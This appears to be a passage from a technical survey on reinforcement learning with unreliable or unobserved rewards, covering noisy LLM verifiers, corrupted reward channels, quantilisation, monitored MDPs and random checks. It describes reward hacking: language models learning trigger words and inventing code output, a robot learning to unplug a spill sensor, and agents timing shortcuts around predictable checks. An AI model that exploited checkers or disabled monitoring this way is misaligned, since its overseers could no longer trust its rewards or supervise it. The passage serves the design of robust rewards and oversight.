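In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections. The backward correction needs both the false positive and false negative rates, and it gets noisier as J shrinks. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate and was more stable under heavy noise. To estimate that rate during training, they have a small language model recheck about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects.

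Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Some of the benefit may come from larger updates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate.

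El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips could do much more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected training lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Correction recovered up to 6.7 points on mathematics when the rewards came from real reward models. The researchers trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points in a short test, so some of the loss may come from the setup.

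With a KL penalty, errors that would otherwise only slow learning can permanently worsen the policy. At the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier for buttons A and B, the best policy presses A 88% of the time. If errors shrink the reward gap to 0.12, this share falls to 77%, and longer training can't recover the loss. Dividing the rewards by J restores the original balance between reward and penalty.

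All these corrections assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Zhu and Kang tested a case where this isn't true by replacing reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Gupta and Joshi report average losses of 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Unlike a random flip, a wrong reference rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it.

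### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using the GRPO variant DAPO. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Checker during training | Qwen | OLMo |
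|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

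Random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Systematic false negatives were fairly harmless because the models learned to avoid them. In one test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers initially earned no reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

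Systematic false positives did lasting damage because the models learned to produce them. When nearly every response contained "Certainly", nearly all of them earned a reward of 1. The advantages within each group were then zero, so learning stalled and accuracy plateaued.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the models behaved differently when they used each word. After "Certainly", they usually solved the problem normally. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. The reward strengthened this behavior until the models almost never gave a correct answer. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

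To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have had under an accurate checker. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared before they could do harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

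For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. When the checker rewarded it, OLMo learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and accuracy still reached 89% when the checker rewarded it.

The initial error rate of the reward poorly predicts the model's final accuracy. A checker that accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, at first accepted fewer wrong answers than one that allowed errors on both sides. But the models trained with the one-sided checkers ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward pushed their answers consistently in one direction.

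Researchers have seen similar behaviour with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language-model judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning. During training, 94% of the trained model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

### Why a trigger that pays half the time can fail

The "python" trigger was much less harmful when the checker didn't always reward it. When the checker accepted 80% of the wrong answers that contained the word, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then started to recover after about 100 steps. When the checker accepted 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger, and learning was only slightly delayed.

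Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage was too low at 50%. This can't be the full explanation, because conditional advantage is calculated from accurate rewards and doesn't depend on how often the trigger produces a reward.

J helps explain the recovery. Suppose a share f of wrong answers containing the trigger are rewarded. Among responses that contain the trigger, the false positive rate is then f and there are no false negatives, so J is 1 − f. When f is 1, J is 0, so once every response contains the trigger, correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones and nothing pushes the model back towards solving the problem. Correct answers still have a small advantage at f = 0.8, where J is 0.2, and a larger one at f = 0.5, where J is 0.5.

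The model must also learn to favour the trigger. A response with made-up code is almost always wrong, so it earns about f on average. An ordinary response earns a reward as often as the model is correct, so ordinary responses earn more once the model's accuracy without the trigger exceeds f. Qwen reaches about 86% accuracy with an accurate checker, so it can easily exceed an f of 50%, can only just exceed 80%, and can never exceed 100%.

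At the start of training, however, Qwen was right only about 20% of the time, so even a trigger rewarded half the time earned more on average than an ordinary attempt. The model probably didn't adopt the trigger because "python" was rare at first, and ordinary accuracy passed 50% before its use could spread. If so, a trigger rewarded half the time could still do serious damage when it is common from the beginning.

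## What can be done when the agent cannot see or trust its reward?

To correct for errors in a reward, a designer needs an estimate of how often they occur, and may not have one. The reward may be wrong in a few situations that look just like the rest, or the agent may not see the reward at all. Some designers make the reward hard to predict on purpose, for example by checking work at random, so that the agent can't easily exploit it.

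### Rewards that are wrong in unknown places

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In their model, every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

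observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

In most states the function leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, but its regret depends on the true reward.

Robust averaging doesn't help with the shower, because the agent sees the same false reward of 1 on every visit, so repeated visits don't reveal the error. The method relies on most rewards being genuine, as they are when Maity and Mitra's attacker falsifies a small share of the rewards for each action.

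Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can do well in every task if every kind of corruption is possible. Each task then has a counterpart in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both tasks, and its expected true rewards over t steps in the two tasks add up to t. Suppose one of two buttons, A and B, gives a true reward of 1 on every press and the other gives 0. An agent that always presses A gets the maximum reward in one task and none in the other. Tossing a coin before each press to choose the button earns half the maximum on average in both tasks, and no policy can guarantee more. In general, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

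An agent can still do badly when the designer knows something about the corruption. Suppose the designer knows that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common (at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on). Under these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues construct tasks with 100 states, only two of them corrupt, in which an ordinary agent has a regret of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. A Bayesian agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, and it has no data to show whether that state is corrupt.

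### Checking one state from another

If the robot learns about the shower only by standing in it, it can't detect that the reading is faulty. It could detect the fault if it were also able to ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose two rooms are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. These could be the true rewards, but both rooms could also be worth 0 (if the second is corrupt) or 1 (if the first is). Suppose instead that the agent receives a report on both rooms in each room, and both reports give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The reports must be right, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

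More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state that the designer knows to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of the reports are false. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough. The proof guarantees only that learning takes a finite time on average. For a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, its bound is about 76 quadrillion steps. The bound is this large because it assumes that the agent moves at random, and an agent that planned its route would need far fewer steps.

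Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare ways of teaching an agent what people want. An agent that infers people's goals by watching them act learns mainly about states close to its own, so it may not get enough independent reports. An agent could instead satisfy the condition by learning from stories, which can describe any situation and which it can receive in many places, or from careful evaluations that a person gives while the agent is in a laboratory with reliable sensors.

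However, the vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. If every evaluator wrongly approves of standing in the shower, all the reports will agree and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling systematic human errors requires different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among good options

If the agent can't cross-check its rewards, it can still avoid relying on the highest one. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random among options that look good enough. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

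Under the assumption that good states are common, at least a share 1 − δ of the N states will be on the list. At most q of these are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0. The average true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × [1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)]

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))². With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.968 and the list has about 32 states. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its average true reward is at least about 0.94.

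Quantilisation's random choice helps because an agent that maximises observed reward seeks out states whose observed reward is higher than their true reward. Randomising protects against a worst case that would defeat any fixed choice, as it does when EXP3 faces an adversary. If corruption affected states at random, regardless of the agent's preferences, quantilisation would not have this advantage.

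The randomness in ordinary exploration doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0, and the other action leads to a state worth slightly less than 1. An ε-greedy agent goes to the corrupt state almost every time, because it prefers that state and most of its random actions also lead there. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has a 50% chance of picking the good one.

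Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step. The last row gives the expected true reward for an agent that is equally likely to settle on any tile that shows 0.9 or more.

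| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Equal chance for each tile | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goals, the quantilisers did about as well as predicted in the last row, and much better than Q-learning. Their results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

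The results with one goal are harder to explain. No tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same two tiles and should do equally well. But the average at δ = 0.8 implies that the agent settled on the goal in only about 5% of runs. This is too far below 50% to be chance, so the program must have differed from the simple definition. The grid also has too few good tiles for the guarantee to apply.

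In many tasks the agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among whole policies. Sampling from all policies with high observed reward could fail, because many of them might lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidates to earn their rewards in separate sets of states. The general version of their method has to evaluate every fixed policy first, which they say makes it impractical.

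Quantilisation also gives up some observed reward. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned about 20% more points than a winning strategy. A quantiliser would have to give up roughly that margin before it could choose ordinary ways of winning. The loss is worthwhile there, but if the highest score had reflected the true reward, the agent would have lost those points without any benefit.

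### Paying to see the reward

In a clinical trial, the reward may be a patient's outcome, which takes an expensive test to measure. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies agents that must pay a cost c each time they choose to see a reward. The agent receives the reward whether or not it pays to see it.

When an agent chooses among buttons over a known number of presses and can pay to see its reward, the best strategy is to pay at first and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't pay now, it will know no more at the next press and will have fewer presses left in which to use any information, so paying can't become worthwhile later.

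Suppose an agent knows that one of buttons A and B is better by 0.2, but not which. Guessing loses 0.1 per press on average. Seeing 48 rewards from each button identifies the better one about 98% of the time, but at c = 1 it reduces the agent's total reward by 96. The agent makes up this loss after about 1,000 further presses. If it has fewer presses left than that, it should guess or look at fewer rewards.

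Charges for observation matter most when the gap is small. If the gap is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the agent needs 100 times as many observations. When observation is free, the reward it loses by testing the worse button rises only tenfold, from about 10 to 96, because each wrong press loses a tenth as much. But the total charge for observations rises a hundredfold, from 96 to 9,600. Worst-case regret over n presses therefore grows in proportion to n^(2/3) when the agent has to pay for observations, compared with n^(1/2) when it doesn't. Over a million presses, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

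Many standard exploration methods never choose to observe the reward when observing it carries a penalty of c. They try an action because it might be the best one, but taking action A and observing its reward is always worse by c than taking A without observing. Randomised value functions have the same weakness, because observing is a waste in every world the agent might imagine. Estimating the value of one more observation doesn't work well either, since a single reward rarely changes which action looks best, so the agent stops observing too soon.

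Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many observations it would take for the second-best button to catch up with the best. The agent makes these observations only if their total cost is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In small simulations, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, instead treat the problem as planning, with the agent's knowledge as part of its state.

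In tasks with many steps where looking at a reward carries a penalty, the agent should look only when the information could change what it does. One test used a long corridor that forks at the end. The agent has to walk the corridor whatever the rewards along it are, so it should look only at those at the two ends of the fork. Algorithms that estimated the value of information for each state did better in this corridor, but worse than a simpler method in a chain of states with a reward only at the end. When the penalty was high, never looking did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues caution that the experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

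### Why "unseen" doesn't mean zero

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) covers more ways for an agent to see its reward than accepting a penalty for each observation. It adds a second process, the monitor, which determines what the agent sees and has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, a household robot may receive feedback only when its owner is home, or only after it switches on a sensor that uses power. At each step the agent sees either a number or a marker that means "no reward observed". Its goal is to maximize the sum of all rewards from the task and the monitor, including those it doesn't see.

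Recording unseen rewards as zero can make an agent prefer the wrong action, as with the buttons whose payments were only sometimes displayed. With penalties, the agent can also learn to avoid being monitored. Suppose a robot is penalized 0.2 for the extra time it takes to carry water carefully, and carrying it carelessly causes a spill half the time, for a penalty of 1. While the spill sensor is on, carelessness averages −0.5, so the robot correctly learns to be careful. But if it can unplug the sensor, carelessness has a recorded average of 0, so the robot learns to unplug the sensor and carry water carelessly, even though carelessness still causes just as many spills.

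When a reward is missing, the agent can fill the gap with an estimate, such as the average reward it has seen for the same action in the same state while the sensor was on. If it skipped the update instead, it would never learn the value of anything it does with the sensor off. Estimating rewards this way relies on the monitor changing only what the agent sees, not what its actions are worth. Parisi and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning converges to the best policy if the agent can reach every combination of states and actions, each reward is visible under at least some conditions, and the monitor never shows a false number.

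The agent still has to find out how to make rewards visible. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins and walks to the nearer one. It sees no reward there, so its estimate doesn't change and it makes the same choice every time. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pushing the button.

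Parisi and colleagues address this by separating exploration from value estimates. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including actions that affect the monitor. At step t it finds the state and action with the lowest count N. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, it goes to that state and tries that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, this guarantees only about 14 tries of each combination in a million steps, too few to tell buttons A and B apart reliably. A threshold of 0.1 raises the number to about 138. They prove that the method converges to the best policy, and report that it did better than existing methods on a set of small tasks.

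Some rewards may never be visible. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025) have the agent assume the lowest possible reward in these cases, while it remains optimistic about what it can still find out. If cleaning a room without sensors could be worth anything from −1 to 1, this agent treats it as −1 and stays away, even if it is worth 0.8. An optimistic agent would treat it as 1 and keep going back, and it could never discover a mistake. Pessimism guarantees the best worst-case result, but it makes the agent miss good options that it can't verify.

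An agent with a neural network can guess unseen rewards from similar situations, so it may not need to see every reward. But it can also apply what it has learned to situations where the lesson doesn't hold. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls this overgeneralization, and reduces it by making the agent more cautious where its reward estimates are uncertain. The paper calls a task hopeless if no reward is ever visible.

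### Random checks

A designer who can't afford to check every episode can check a random share of them. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.6 and an undetected shortcut gives 1. The designer checks 20% of episodes, and a shortcut that a check catches gets a penalty of F instead of its reward. The shortcut's average reward is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × F

The shortcut's average reward is below 0.6 only if the penalty F is greater than 1. If the designer only withholds the reward (F = 0), the shortcut still averages 0.8, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will take it. The fewer episodes the designer checks, the larger the penalty has to be.

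| Share of episodes checked | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 1% | 39 |

These figures assume that checks always catch a shortcut. If checks miss half of the shortcuts, checking 20% of episodes has the same effect as perfect checks on 10%, and the penalty must exceed 3.

The lower average reward deters the agent, not the randomness itself. With F = 1.5, the shortcut averages 0.5, and a certain reward of 0.5 for every shortcut would discourage it equally. But the designer would have to detect every shortcut to give that certain reward, while random checks produce the same average with a fifth of the checking. The same reasoning fits the trigger word that language models ignored when it was rewarded half the time, since ordinary answers then earned more on average.

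The agent must not be able to predict the checks, though. If the designer checks every fifth episode and the agent can count episodes, it can do the task properly on the fifth and take the shortcut on the other four. It then averages 0.92 per episode and is never penalized.

Rare checks also slow down learning. A penalty of 2 with 20% checks and a penalty of 59 with 1% checks both give the shortcut an average of 0.4. To tell this from 0.6 by two standard errors, an agent needs to try the shortcut about 144 times in the first case and about 3,560 times in the second. It is caught about 29 times in the first case and about 36 times in the second. With 1% checks, the agent therefore needs slightly more catches to learn, and they are spread over many more episodes, during which the shortcut can become a habit. The chance that an agent's first ten shortcuts all go uncaught is 11% with 20% checks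 and 90% with 1% checks.

The rule about averages doesn't hold for GRPO, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose four of eight rollouts take the shortcut and the designer checks 20% of rollouts. In 41% of such groups, the checks catch no shortcuts, so each shortcut gets an advantage of +1 and each honest rollout gets −1. If the checks catch one shortcut, its advantage can't fall below −2.65, however large the penalty. The other seven rollouts, including three successful shortcuts, get at most about +0.38 on average. Across all such groups, shortcuts have a higher average advantage than honest rollouts, by about 0.49 with a penalty of 2 and by about 0.29 even with an unlimited penalty.

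So GRPO can still strengthen the shortcut when the penalty should make honesty the better choice, and raising the penalty further doesn't help. Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the ordinary calculation. Checking more often also works. In evenly split groups like these, a very large penalty starts to favour honesty when the designer checks about a quarter of rollouts.

### Random graders and secret criteria

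The designer can also choose one of several reward models at random to score each episode. Suppose there are five models, honest work earns 0.6 from each, and a trick earns 1 from any model it fools and 0 from the rest. A trick that fools one model averages 0.2, so the agent avoids it, but a trick that fools four averages 0.8, so the agent learns it. Averaging the scores of all five models would give the same result with less noise, so choosing one at random only saves the computation of running the other four.

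Taking the lowest of the five scores would be a stronger deterrent, because the trick would then earn 0 unless it fooled every model. This form of cross-checking requires running all five models on the same response, and good work would lose its reward if even one model wrongly rejected it.

Keeping the criteria secret gives only temporary protection if they affect the reward, because an agent can learn from a rule without reading it. If longer answers earn 0.1 more on average, the agent will learn to write longer answers even if no one has told it that length counts. A criterion that never affects the reward remains secret, but it can't discourage anything during training. The designer can still use it as a separate test to check whether the agent has learned a shortcut that the reward didn't penalize.
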